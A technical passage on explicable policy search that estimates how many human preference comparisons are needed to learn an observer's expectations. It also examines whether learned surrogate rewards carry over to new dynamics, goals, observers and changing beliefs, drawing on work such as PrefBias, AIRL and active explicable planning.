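Explicable policy search also requires an estimate of how much more expected one segment is than another, because the agent weighs expectedness against task reward. If an observer picks the first segment of a pair 90% of the time, the correct gap in the surrogate reward u_H is 2.20. After 100 answers about that pair, the 95% margin of error is still about ±0.65. With a reconciliation weight λ of 2, that is an uncertainty of ±1.3 points of task reward.

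A hundred clips make 4,950 pairs, so a program that treated every pair separately, at 194 answers each, would need about 960,000 answers. Learning is practical only because the program assumes that pairs have something in common, so it can use an answer about one car braking hard to learn about other cars that brake hard.

### A bound for simple rewards

The effect of this assumption is easiest to calculate when the reward is a weighted sum of d features, such as the distance to the car in front. Let w be the true weights and ŵ the weights the program fits to n answers. A standard bound for the Bradley–Terry model is that, with probability at least 1 − η,

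‖ŵ − w‖_(Σ + κI) ≤ C × √( (d + log(1/η)) / (v²n) + κB² )

Its parts have the following meanings:

- The left side is the error in the weights. The matrix Σ records how much the two segments of a pair differ in each feature, averaged over the pairs. If both cars brake equally hard in every pair, the answers reveal nothing about the weight on braking, and the bound barely limits the error in it.
- d is the number of weights to learn. Twice as many features need roughly twice as many answers.
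- η is the chance that the bound fails. Extra confidence is cheap, since cutting η from 5% to 0.1% raises log(1/η) only from 3.0 to 6.9.
- v measures how informative the most lopsided possible pair is. If M is the largest possible gap in summed reward between two segments, v = 1/(2 + exp(M) + exp(−M)). It is 0.25 when M is 0 and 0.09 when M is 2.20.
- n is the number of answers. Halving the sampling error takes four times as many.
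- κ is a small constant that keeps the estimate stable when some feature hardly varies, and B is the largest length that w may have. The stability comes at the price of a bias, κB², which shrinks only if the program lowers κ as answers accumulate.

C is a constant that does not depend on n, and without its value the bound shows how the required number grows but not what it is. An approximation for large n gives actual numbers. If the observer picks the more expected segment of a typical pair with probability p, the average squared error in the predicted gap is about d / (n × p × (1 − p)). With four features, a typical error of 0.2 in the gap requires:

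| How often the observer picks the more expected segment | Answers needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 400 |
| 75% | 533 |
| 90% | 1,111 |
| 99% | 10,101 |

Questions with obvious answers therefore teach the program little, and expectation comparisons easily become obvious. Under the choice formula, the observer who thinks the drone holds its course with probability 0.95 has a 95% chance of picking a step in which it does so over one in which it drifts. With two such steps in each segment, the chance rises to 99.7%. Almost every answer is then the same, so the program learns that drifting is surprising but not how surprising.

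The bound doesn't apply to Gong and Zhang's surrogate reward, which is a neural network. In the navigation tasks, a network of the size they describe has 67,586 adjustable parameters. If each one counted as a feature, the same accuracy would take at least 6.8 million answers. Networks can learn from far fewer because they tend to fit much simpler functions than their number of parameters suggests, so the required number has to come from experiments. GeReL used only seven rated runs per person, but it estimates just a few feature weights and starts from a prior.

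### Eight hundred scripted answers

The closest experimental count comes from PrefBias, a method in Gong's dissertation. PrefBias uses comparisons to find out what a person really wants, so it tries to remove the effect of false beliefs, which explicable policy search keeps. It learns a reward function and the person's believed dynamics from the same answers. Its choice model weights each segment by the probability of the segment's results under the believed dynamics times the exponential of its summed reward.

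Gong tested PrefBias on two navigation tasks much like those for explicable policy search. In one, an icy corridor and a sandy corridor lead to the goal, and the simulated person again trusts the agent on the wrong one. In the other, the person again exaggerates the danger of a pit. With 800 answers, PrefBias matched an agent that had access to the true reward.

Answering 800 questions at ten seconds each takes 2 hours and 13 minutes, but a group can share the work. In the delivery-van study by Knox and colleagues, 50 people gave 1,812 usable choices, or about 36 each. At that rate, 800 answers would take about 22 people. But Gong and Zhang also want their method to tune a machine to its individual user, such as the owner of a self-driving car, and in that case all the answers have to come from one person.

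The figure of 800 answers is an uncertain guide for several reasons. The answers came from a program that followed the reward and beliefs Gong had written, and people answer less consistently. Explicable policy search might need fewer answers, because it learns one function where PrefBias learns two. But it might need more, because a good explicability score depends on how large the gaps in u_H are, while PrefBias succeeds if the agent takes the right corridor. The tasks were also small. In the game Lunar Lander, with a wind the simulated person didn't know about, PrefBias did not do as well as the agent with the true reward.

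Gong's baseline was PEBBLE, a 2021 algorithm that learns a single reward from comparisons and assumes the person's beliefs are correct. In the two-corridor task, PEBBLE's agent at first earned as much as the agent with the true reward. Its return then fell because the learned reward led it to avoid the ice and take the sandy corridor. This was a failure for Gong's purpose, but an explicable agent is supposed to learn this kind of expectation, so the number of answers PEBBLE needed before it switched corridors would be more relevant here than the 800.

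### Asking better questions

Since obvious questions waste answers, a program can save some by choosing its pairs. Gong describes two common ways to do this. Both draw three times as many random pairs as the program needs and keep the best third:

- *Entropy-based selection* keeps the pairs whose answer a single predictor finds hardest to guess.
- *Disagreement-based selection* trains several predictors and keeps the pairs on which their predictions vary most.

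Disagreement among the predictors is the better sign that an answer will improve the predictions, because accurate predictors will agree when two segments are equally expected. If half of the predictors give 10% and the other half 90%, an answer will show which half is closer to the truth.

Gong added a third way to choose pairs, designed to expose false beliefs. It picks pairs on which the predicted answer changes most, measured by KL divergence, when the program replaces its estimate of the believed dynamics with its estimate of the true ones. If the program predicts that someone who understands ice would pick the first segment 90% of the time and someone who fears ice would pick it 10% of the time, the divergence is 1.76. For predictions of 60% and 50%, it is only 0.02. If the person does understand ice, about two answers to pairs of the first kind would on average give odds of 20 to 1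 that they do, but it would take about 150 answers to pairs of the second kind.

In the experiment, this method did only slightly better than the others. Gong suggests that its questions revealed a lot about the person's beliefs but too little about the reward. That problem would matter less for explicable policy search, which doesn't have to separate beliefs from reward.

Because the program keeps one pair in three, there is also a limit on how much selection can reduce the number of comparisons needed. If 1% of random pairs are informative, at most 3% of the selected pairs are. Drawing a hundred candidates for every question would raise this limit and take only more computing time, but it would help only if the agent's recorded behaviour contains informative pairs.

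### Using information that needs no answers

Early in training, a comparison often reveals little about what the observer expects. If an untrained car swerves at random, for example, both clips in a pair look absurd. PEBBLE therefore trains the agent before collecting any comparisons, using an entropy-based reward for visiting as many different states as possible. The first clips then cover more of the task, but they may still show nothing an observer would expect, because an agent can visit many states without driving sensibly.

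A good starting guess can also reduce the number of answers needed. PrefBias treats a person's beliefs as a distorted version of the truth, so it starts with the dynamics the agent has learned from its own experience, which requires no effort from the observer. In Gong's navigation task, this gave more accurate estimates of both the belief and the reward than a random starting point. The guess should help most when the person is wrong about only one thing, such as ice.

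Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, go further with unlabelled data. Their method, DROPJ, works as follows:

1. The program learns a simulator from recordings of past runs, which contain no rewards or human judgements.
2. A person plays in this simulator for a few minutes, deliberately producing varied clips, including crashes.
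3. The program takes pairs of segments from these clips, and a person says which is better and why. The program fits a reward to the answers.
4. The agent acts in the real world by trying out possible actions in the simulator and choosing those with the highest predicted reward.

Earlier methods of this kind alternate between generating clips and asking a person about them, which keeps the person waiting through a long process. In tests with real users on a car-racing game, Kazantzidis and colleagues found that clips made by a player greatly reduced computing time and could improve the agent's driving.

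If the second step were copied for explicability, people who played in the simulator and then answered the questions might lose the false expectation that the program is meant to learn. The simulator imitates the true dynamics, so a player who brakes on simulated sleet will find out that the brakes don't grip. Having one person play and another answer could avoid this.

### Adding a reason

DROPJ gets more information from each answer by letting the person add, after choosing a segment, that the other one was unsafe. The program turns each answer into a label μ between 0 and 1, the probability that its prediction should match. With the weights Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest, μ is 0.75 if the person prefers the first segment for an ordinary reason and 1 if they prefer it because the second is unsafe. Preferring the second segment gives 0.25 or 0, and a tie gives 0.5, so there are five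 possible labels, which can carry up to 2.3 bits.

For a single pair, a label of 0.75 makes the program fit a reward gap of log 3 ≈ 1.10. A label of 1 has no finite best gap, so training keeps widening it. Safety thus counts for more than, for example, quick progress along the track. Kazantzidis and colleagues report that such reasons can make the deployed agent significantly safer, though it sometimes performs worse or becomes less safe in another respect.

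These labels would distort an explicability score because the size of the gap would depend on weights the designer chooses, not just on the observer's inconsistency. If an observer picks the first segment 90% of the time and always for an ordinary reason, the average label is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70. The fitted gap is then 0.85, whereas the choice formula gives 2.20.

For expectation comparisons, it would be better if the observer could instead say whether the less expected segment was odd because of what the car did or because of what happened afterwards. That would help the program tell a surprising choice from a surprising result, which an answer without a reason doesn't distinguish. The labels would not have to change.

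### Errors that more answers cannot reduce

All these improvements reduce sampling error, the part of the error that comes from having too few answers. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) analyses a case in which another part of the error remains no matter how many answers there are.

Here, the program can't observe the full state of the world. A drone without a wind sensor, for example, has to infer the wind from how it drifts. The program keeps a probability distribution over the possible states and updates it after each action and observation, using a model of the dynamics learned from data. It then fits a reward to people's comparisons, using these inferred states instead of the real ones. If the model is slightly wrong, each update adds a new error, and the program ends up matching people's answers to the wrong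 situations.

Zolnouri and Cayci prove a three-part bound on the error in the learned reward. The first part is sampling error, which shrinks with more comparisons. The second is mismatch error, which depends on the learned model's accuracy. The third, as in the simpler bound, is the bias from the constant that stabilises the estimate.

The mismatch stays under control only if old errors fade faster than new ones arrive. Zolnouri and Cayci show that after t steps, the expected distance between the program's distribution and the correct one is at most

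c × (1 − αᵗ) / (1 − α), with α = (1 − κ_P) × (4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1

Here c grows with the error in the model. κ_P is the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions of any two states after the same action, and κ_Φ is the corresponding overlap for observations. With κ_P = 0.8 and κ_Φ = 0.5, α is 0.5, and the distance never exceeds 2c. If κ_P drops to 0.5, α rises to 1.25 and the guarantee no longer holds.

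This condition rules out most tasks that explicable policy search is meant for. For example, two drones at opposite ends of a field cannot reach the same place in one step, so κ_P is 0 and α is at least 1. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the errors stay small in such tasks, though they may, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

The false model in this analysis is the program's, not an observer's false model of the drone, whose effects explicable policy search is meant to learn. Gong and Zhang's program also makes assumptions that can be wrong, and more answers reduce its sampling error but not the error from those assumptions. For example, because the surrogate reward ignores where the drone ends up, its fitted value for a windy step was −1.01 instead of −1.52. If the sampling error is 0.5 after 100 answers, it falls to about 0.05 after 10,000, but the difference of 0.51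 remains. Likewise, if people choose more consistently than the formula assumes, extra answers make the estimated gap more precise, but it remains too large.

### Language models as stand-in observers

A language model could take the observer's place, since it can answer thousands of questions. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, tested whether such models judge robot behaviour as people do. They wrote 20 situations, one for each combination of five settings and four kinds of behaviour, including explicable behaviour, which only five situations dealt with. Each situation described a robot, its goal and its plan, and asked, for instance, whether an observer would find the plan explicable. A hundred people, 20 for each setting, answered the same questions.

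The September 2023 version of GPT-4 did about as well as people on these questions. A statistical test found no significant difference between its answers and theirs. But with 20 situations, the test could have detected only a large difference, and it compared overall distributions without checking whether the model and the people made the same mistakes. People also agreed less with GPT-4's explanations for explicability than with those for any other kind of behaviour, with an average of 3.47 out of 5, compared with 4.0 or more for the others.

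Verma and colleagues then made small changes to the texts. When they added that the observer could not see the robot, the correct answer became "can't say", and GPT-4 gave it in only 1 of the 20 situations. In a separate study, 20 people watched a blurred video of a real robot, and 75% chose "can't say". GPT-4 also did worse when the robot carried a label that the observer could not read.

Another test is weaker evidence against using GPT-4 as a stand-in observer than it seems. GPT-4 switched between "yes" and "no" when Verma and colleagues asked it the same question ten times, but they had set the randomness of its output to the maximum. Some inconsistency is also useful in a stand-in observer, because the choice formula can't measure the size of a gap without it. But that inconsistency would have to match human inconsistency, and this test didn't compare the two.

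The failure with the unseen robot matters more for explicable policy search, because a stand-in observer needs the same ability to keep track of what the observer knows. It has to answer as someone who doesn't know about the wind, even if the description it receives mentions wind. But much more capable models have replaced GPT-4 since 2023, so its score doesn't show how well they would do.

A newer model could pass every one of these tests and still be unsuitable as a stand-in for people, because at least some of the texts state what the observer expects. In one, the observer expects a rover to go down three squares and then right two, and doesn't know that the way is blocked. The model only has to compare the rover's actual path with this description. Explicable policy search has to learn what people expect, so a stand-in would have to predict, without being told, that most people expect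 a car to brake on sleet.

The language model's mistakes would then act like a mismatch error. Suppose people pick braking over steering 90% of the time and the language model picks it 80% of the time. With enough of the language model's answers, the program will settle on a gap of 1.39 instead of people's 2.20. Human answers can reveal this error, but it takes about 108 of them on that one pair for an 80% chance of detecting it. Checking many pairs at once would take fewer answers per pair, for the same reason that learning from many pairs does.

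## Whether learned explicability carries over

Learning a surrogate reward took 800 answers in Gong's simulations of a related method, so a designer would like to reuse one. Whether this works depends on what has changed since the observer answered. The surrogate is u_H = log T_H + log π_H, and each kind of change affects these terms differently:

| What changes | Believed dynamics T_H | Expected policy π_H | Is the old surrogate still right? |
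|---|---|---|---|
| The true dynamics, without the observer knowing | Same | Same | Yes, if it depends on the next state |
| The goal, and the observer knows it | Same | Different | Wrong about choices |
| The observer | May differ | May differ | Only where the two people agree |
| The same observer's beliefs | Different | Usually different | Wrong about results and often about choices |

### New true dynamics

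Neither term contains the true dynamics T_A. If people judged a drone in calm air, their expectations should still hold in a wind they know nothing about. The agent has to relearn its policy because its actions now have different results, but it can keep the surrogate.

Gong and Zhang's network receives only the state and the action, so the best it can learn is the average of log T_H over the results that occur in training. For an observer who thinks the drone holds its course with probability 0.95, that average is −0.20 in calm air. In a wind that pushes the drone off course half the time, it should be −1.52. A surrogate trained in calm air would therefore understate the average surprise of a windy step by 1.32. Giving the network the next state as well would solve this in principle, since log 0.95 and log 0.05 are the same in any weather. But if the drone never drifted in training, the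 observer never judged a drift, and the network's value for one would be an extrapolation.

Two of Gong and Zhang's experiments come close to testing this kind of transfer. The navigation tasks D3 and D4 differ only in how well the agent actually copes with sand. The paper shows one surrogate for both tasks, and the agent crossed the ice in D3 and the sand in D4. Gong and Zhang don't say whether they learned the surrogate once and reused it, but if they did, it carried over to new dynamics.

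In the other experiment, the driving study, Gong and Zhang collected people's feedback in regular conditions and tested the policies on sleet, according to the appendix. The main paper is less clear because it mentions the sleety day before describing the comparisons. If the appendix is right, feedback about a normal road produced the policy that people rated highest on a sleety one. Finding out whether any explicability was lost in the change of conditions would require a second surrogate learned from comparisons on sleet.

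Gong and Zhang also claim that their method generates behaviour that didn't appear in the scenarios where people gave feedback, such as the detour round the pit in D1 and D2. This isn't evidence of transfer, because the map, the goal and the observer stay the same. The program also draws its comparisons from everything the agent has done so far, so the observer may well have judged such detours during training.

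### A new goal

Suppose a robot stands in a corridor with its goal at the right-hand end. It moves reliably and the observer knows this, so log T_H is 0. The observer expects "right" with probability 0.9 and "left" with probability 0.1. The surrogate is then −0.11 for "right" and −2.30 for "left", so each step left carries a penalty of 2.20 relative to a step right.

Now the goal moves to the left-hand end, and the observer knows it. They expect "left" with probability 0.9, but the old surrogate still penalises "left" by 2.20 per step. If the new goal is five steps away and the reconciliation weight λ is 2, the old surrogate subtracts 23.0 points for walking there, whereas a correct one would subtract 1.1. A reward of 10 at the goal would not be enough to draw the robot left, but a reward of 100 would, and the designer might then not notice the error.

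One remedy is to give the network the goal as an extra input and ask people about several goals. The network could then learn that people expect the robot to head for its goal, wherever that is. Training would need a good variety of goals, since with only two the network could memorise both.

Variety also helps with *causal confusion*. If the goal were always next to a red door, a network that takes camera images as input might learn that people expect the robot to approach red doors. This would fit every answer, and the mistake would become apparent only when the door and the goal were in different places. Gong's campus robot, which keeps to covered paths in sunshine, makes much the same mistake.

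A more thorough remedy uses the fact that beliefs about physics don't depend on the goal. Someone who thinks brakes grip on sleet will think so wherever the car is going. The surrogate adds this belief to the expected policy, but if it depends on the next state, a program can separate them again:

π_H(a | s) = Σ_(s′) exp(u_H(s, a, s′))

T_H(s′ | s, a) = exp(u_H(s, a, s′)) / π_H(a | s)

For example, suppose the observer thinks the robot moves right with probability 0.9, and that such a move succeeds with probability 0.95. The exponentials of the surrogate are 0.855 for a successful move and 0.045 for a slip. Their sum is 0.9, which is π_H, and dividing 0.855 by 0.9 recovers 0.95. The constant that comparisons leave undetermined cancels out in this division, so the program can recover the believed dynamics without knowing the constant.

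The program also needs the observer's reward r_H to predict the new expected policy. It can then put the new goal into r_H, keep T_H, and work out how the observer would expect the agent to act. GeReL and PrefBias, the two methods that learn beliefs and rewards separately, could in principle do this. In the corridor, they would combine "the goal is on the left" with "the left action moves the robot left" and predict "left" without new human feedback.

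The drawback is a harder inference problem, and errors that were harmless on the old task can become serious on the new one. In the coffee robot example, one person counts a spill as a loss of 4 and the other as a loss of 10, but they want the same behaviour because they disagree about how often an umbrella causes a spill. Now suppose the robot can take a bumpy shortcut, where everyone knows it spills the coffee 30% of the time. The expected loss is 1.2 for the first person and 3 for the second. If the extra time on the smooth path adds a loss of 2, the first person expects the shortcut and the second expects the smooth path. A program that couldn't tell the two people apart could still predict what they expected with the umbrella, but it would get one of them wrong here.

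Gong and Zhang concede in their GeReL paper that learning the believed dynamics makes this ambiguity worse than in ordinary reward learning. The only solutions they know of are built-in assumptions, such as priors. They never change the goal between training and testing in their experiments with explicable policy search, so the corridor problem remains an untested prediction from the formula.

### Rewards that survive a change of dynamics

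A program that keeps r_H separate needs a version of it that remains accurate in new circumstances. There is a good deal of work on this in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. Most of that work considers cases where the dynamics change but the reward stays the same.

In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) train a classifier to distinguish an expert's steps from an agent's, while training the agent to make the two harder to distinguish. In the simplest version, the reward learned by the classifier is the logarithm of the expert's policy, log π. They call this reward "entangled" because the reward for each action depends on what the expert would do in the training environment. The log π_H in the surrogate is the same kind of function.

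Their solution, called AIRL, splits the learned function in two:

f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here g is a reward for being in a state, and h absorbs the part that depends on what the state may lead to. After training, the program keeps g and discards h. Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward, apart from a constant, if the environment is deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state. Their proof also requires the states to be connected. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from some third state, and a chain of such links must join all the states. The corridor meets this condition if the robot stays where it is when it bumps into the end wall. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still relies on the state-only assumption when it states that AIRL can identify the reward.

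Fu and colleagues tested this in a small maze where a wall forced the agent to go round on the left in training and on the right afterwards. The agent reached the goal consistently only with the reward learned by the state-only version of AIRL. The other learned rewards favored its old path, which was now blocked. In a second test, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run and then lost the use of its two front legs. The state-only reward carried over, but with a large loss in performance. The ant learned to crawl on its hind legs and scored 130.3, averaged over five runs, compared with −58.8 for a policy copied directly from the expert and 315.5 for an agent trained on the true reward.

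The maze result needs a different reading for explicability, because an observer who doesn't know that the wall has moved still expects the old path. A surrogate that favours that path is therefore correct until the observer sees the new wall. The surrogate also can't depend only on the state, since it has to distinguish "left" from "right" in the same place. Restricting r_H to states is useful if the observer cares only about states, but it would not suit a passenger who dislikes hard braking in itself.

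Without such a restriction, a learned reward is not guaranteed to carry over to a new environment. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) considers experts who act optimally or noisily rationally. If the program's model of the expert is right, a reward learned from noisily rational behaviour ranks all policies correctly in the environment where the program learned it. But if the dynamics differ in even one state, some rewards that fit the behaviour perfectly are as wrong as possible by the paper's measure. The same is true if the discount factor changes, except in trivial environments where actions don't affect what happens next.

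A simple case shows how a tiny change could do so much damage. Suppose an action succeeds 99% of the time. A reward of 0 for both outcomes has the same average as a reward of 1,000 for success and −99,000 for failure, so we cannot tell from the expert's behaviour which is right. If the success rate falls to 98%, the first average stays at 0 and the second drops to −1,000.

This is a worst case, and a network with clipped outputs is unlikely to learn such extreme numbers. Expectation comparisons also provide information that behaviour does not, because a person can compare a clip in which an action succeeds with one in which it fails, and the answer gives information about each result separately. The theorem is therefore a much greater concern for programs that learn from behaviour alone, or that ignore the next state, than for a surrogate fitted to clips of many different results.

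Learned explicability carries over more easily when only the starting state changes. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that a reward learned under the standard assumptions remains valid for any distribution of starting states. However, a network may still do badly in states that no comparison covered.

Another approach is to learn from several environments. In *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), two experts share a reward but act under different dynamics. The reward carries over to a third environment exactly when watching an expert there would reveal nothing more about the reward. This can happen even when the first two environments don't fully identify the reward. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats exact transfer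 as unrealistic with limited data and instead requires the best policy for the learned reward to be within ε of the optimum in every environment of a given set.

For an explicable car, this would mean asking the same passenger about dry roads, snow and gravel. The relevant dynamics would be the passenger's beliefs about each surface. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program can usually observe or simulate the dynamics, but here it would have to infer them from the same answers.

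### A new observer

Both terms of the surrogate describe one person's mind, so using it for someone else is safe only if the two people expect the same things. The only human evidence on this comes from Gong and Zhang's driving study, in which the people who rated the explicable policy highest had not contributed to its training.

The raters were much like the people whose answers trained the policy. Gong and Zhang recruited both groups on the same website, and their average ages were 39 and 38. The belief was also common, since 12 of the 14 people in the first group expected the brakes to work. Nobody rated a policy trained on their own answers, so the study cannot show how much better a personal surrogate would have done.

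Pooling people's answers can produce a surrogate that fits no one. Suppose the 12 people who trusted the brakes would each pick a braking clip over a steering clip 90% of the time, and the other two would do so 10% of the time. If everyone answers equally often, they pick braking in 79% of comparisons, and the fitted gap between the clips is 1.30 in favour of braking. The correct gap is 2.20 for the majority and −2.20 for the minority. The agent would give the majority's expectation too little weight and do the opposite of what the minority expects.

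Data from earlier observers may still be a useful starting point. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) trains a preference model on data from earlier tasks and then adapts it to a new task with a few questions. This made it practical to train robot policies on real users' answers. A designer could likewise train a model on earlier observers' answers and then adapt it to a new observer.

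In the driving example, a new user has a 2 in 14 chance of belonging to the minority. If this user picks steering over braking twice, the chance rises to 93%. Two answers are enough because the program has already learned both kinds of driver and only has to tell them apart. Learning a belief that no earlier observer held would take far more answers. Likewise, a program trained only on people who expect "right" would have little to adapt from when the goal moves left.

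### When watching changes what people expect

Gong and Zhang assume that watching the agent does not easily change the observer's false belief. They consider this reasonable for deep-seated biases. They accept that the belief can change if the observer merely lacks information, and that the agent would then have to keep track of it.

Such a change can quickly make a surrogate wrong. An observer might think braking would bring a return of 10 and steering a return of 8, so the surrogate scores braking 2 higher. After seeing the car skid, the observer may decide that braking brings only 5. They would then favour steering by 3, and another skid would no longer surprise them much. The old surrogate would still reward the car for braking.

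Hanni and Zhang (2021), in *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming*, build a planner for observers who learn from what the robot does. In their example, a robot has to fetch four objects from a burning building. The observer expects it to take the shortest route, but heat harms the robot, so it starts with an object that lets it avoid a long corridor near the fire. The observer infers that the robot avoids fire and now expects it to detour around the next hot passage too. The optimal plan would go straight through that passage because it is short, which would confuse the observer.

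The planner works as follows:

1. The designer lists the features of the robot that people may misunderstand. With k features, each of which a person either knows about or doesn't, there are 2ᵏ possible models of the robot.
2. The program assigns a probability to each model, which represents what the observer believes at the start.
3. After each action, it raises the probability of the models in which that action makes sense.
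4. It scores each action by how probable it is under the observer's current belief, averages the scores over the plan, and weighs the average against the plan's cost.

A simplified example shows the effect. An observer thinks there is a 10% chance of heavy traffic. A taxi picks up a nearby passenger instead of a distant one with probability 0.8 in heavy traffic and 0.2 in light traffic. If it picks up three nearby passengers in a row, the observer's expectations develop like this:

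| Nearby pick-up | How probable it seemed beforehand | Belief in heavy traffic afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.26 | 31% |
| Second | 0.38 | 64% |
| Third | 0.58 | 88% |

If the observer's belief were fixed, every pick-up would seem as unlikely as the first, and the log-probabilities would sum to −4.04, compared with −2.84 for the observer who learns. For the learning observer, the same action is less surprising the third time. A surrogate that depends only on the current state and action cannot represent this drop in surprise, because it would also need what the observer has already seen as an input.

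Hanni and Zhang's formula, as printed, uses the observer's belief after seeing the action. The first pick-up would then count as 0.38 instead of 0.26. This makes surprises look smaller than they are, because the program evaluates a surprising action using a belief that the action has already changed.

They tested the idea with 60 people, 20 for each of three taxi schedules. Participants learned that it was early morning, which suggests light traffic, and that the taxi had current traffic information. Distant guests paid double. In fact, traffic was heavy. The planner's scores and payoffs were:

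| Schedule | Guests, in order | Payoff | Explicability score | What it suggested to participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the task | Far, near, far, near | 5.2 | 0.123 | Mixed views |
| Explicable for a fixed belief | Four far | −2.4 | 0.161 | Light traffic |
| Explicable for a changing belief | Far, then three near | 4.2 | 0.143 | Heavy traffic |

The study is good evidence that people draw conclusions from what an agent does. It is weaker evidence for Hanni and Zhang's other claim, that their schedule is about as explicable as the one for a fixed belief, because the scores come from the model rather than from people, and the fixed-belief schedule still scores better. Participants reported a lower mental workload with the new schedule than with the fixed-belief one, but the difference was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.064).

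In a smaller study, *Active Explicable Planning for Human-Robot Teaming*, Hanni and Zhang (2021) asked 45 people directly about their expectations as they watched a robot collect objects. Participants didn't know the robot's cost of crossing each square. After every action, they estimated this cost and listed the actions they expected next. The plan that assumed a changing belief was closer to their lists at every step than the plan that assumed a fixed belief or the lowest-cost plan, though there is no significance test for this result. The three plans cost 21, 29.4 and 18.2, respectively. Participants who watched either of the other two plans hardly changed their cost estimates, so watching an agent doesn't always teach people much about it.

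Both studies used deterministic actions and a short list of things people might be wrong about, but explicable policy search has no such list. A program that learned T_H and r_H separately could update T_H as the observer watches and recompute the expected policy, but it would need a model of how people learn.

### Meeting a false expectation or correcting it

Participants expected the fixed-belief taxi schedule, but it was unprofitable and made their false belief seem true. In the simplified example, three distant pick-ups would lower the probability the observer assigns to heavy traffic from 10% to about 0.2%, so the observer would be more surprised than before if the taxi later acted sensibly.

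When an agent conforms to an observer's mistaken expectations, how much it reinforces the mistake depends on what the observer thinks the agent is doing. The taxi misled participants because they knew it had traffic information and assumed it was using that information. If they had known that it chose its guests to match their expectations, they would have had no reason to infer anything about the traffic from its choices. A designer could therefore reduce the harm by telling people that the agent adapts to them.

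Whether learned explicability carries over also depends on whether conforming to the observer's expectations tests the observer's belief. If a car brakes on sleet because the passenger expects it to, it will slide, and the passenger will see that the brakes don't grip. In D1 and D2, the observer thinks the agent is unsteady near the pit, and the agent goes round it. The observer never sees the agent pass the pit safely, and so has no reason to revise that belief. The explicability score gives the agent an incentive to avoid places where the observer is wrong about the dynamics, so the method is likely to preserve the beliefs it accommodates best.

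The alternative is to tell people the truth. Gong and Zhang call this the simplest use of an estimated false belief, but say one can only "hope that it would work". In the driving study, most people expected the brakes to work even though they knew the road was sleety, which suggests that mentioning the weather is not enough. But nobody told them that the brakes wouldn't grip, so the study doesn't show that explanation fails.

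Conforming lowers reward on every run, while a successful explanation may be needed only once. In the taxi study, the fixed-belief schedule earned 7.6 less reward than the best one. Suppose an explanation works with probability 0.25, and the taxi goes on conforming if the explanation fails. Over ten schedules, the explanation saves 19 on average, so it is worth giving if the time and annoyance it causes amount to less than that. In the driving study, conforming lowered reward by only 0.9 per run, and the same explanation would save about 2.3 over ten runs. These figures leave out the harm the false belief may do elsewhere, for example if a passenger who still trusts the brakes later drives on sleet.

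A successful explanation changes T_H and usually π_H, which makes the surrogate outdated. A program with a single surrogate would then have to ask a new set of questions. If it instead had separate estimates of the observer's reward and T_H, it could keep the reward, correct the belief about braking, and recompute what the observer now expects.

An agent can also explain some of its differences from what people expect and conform to their expectations otherwise, as the planner by Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati does. Gong and Zhang's method already departs from expectations when meeting them would hurt performance too much, as in D3, where the agent takes the ice. Gong and Zhang say that a real system would need to explain to users why it ignored their preferences. In D3, it would be enough to tell the observer that the agent gets stuck on sand.
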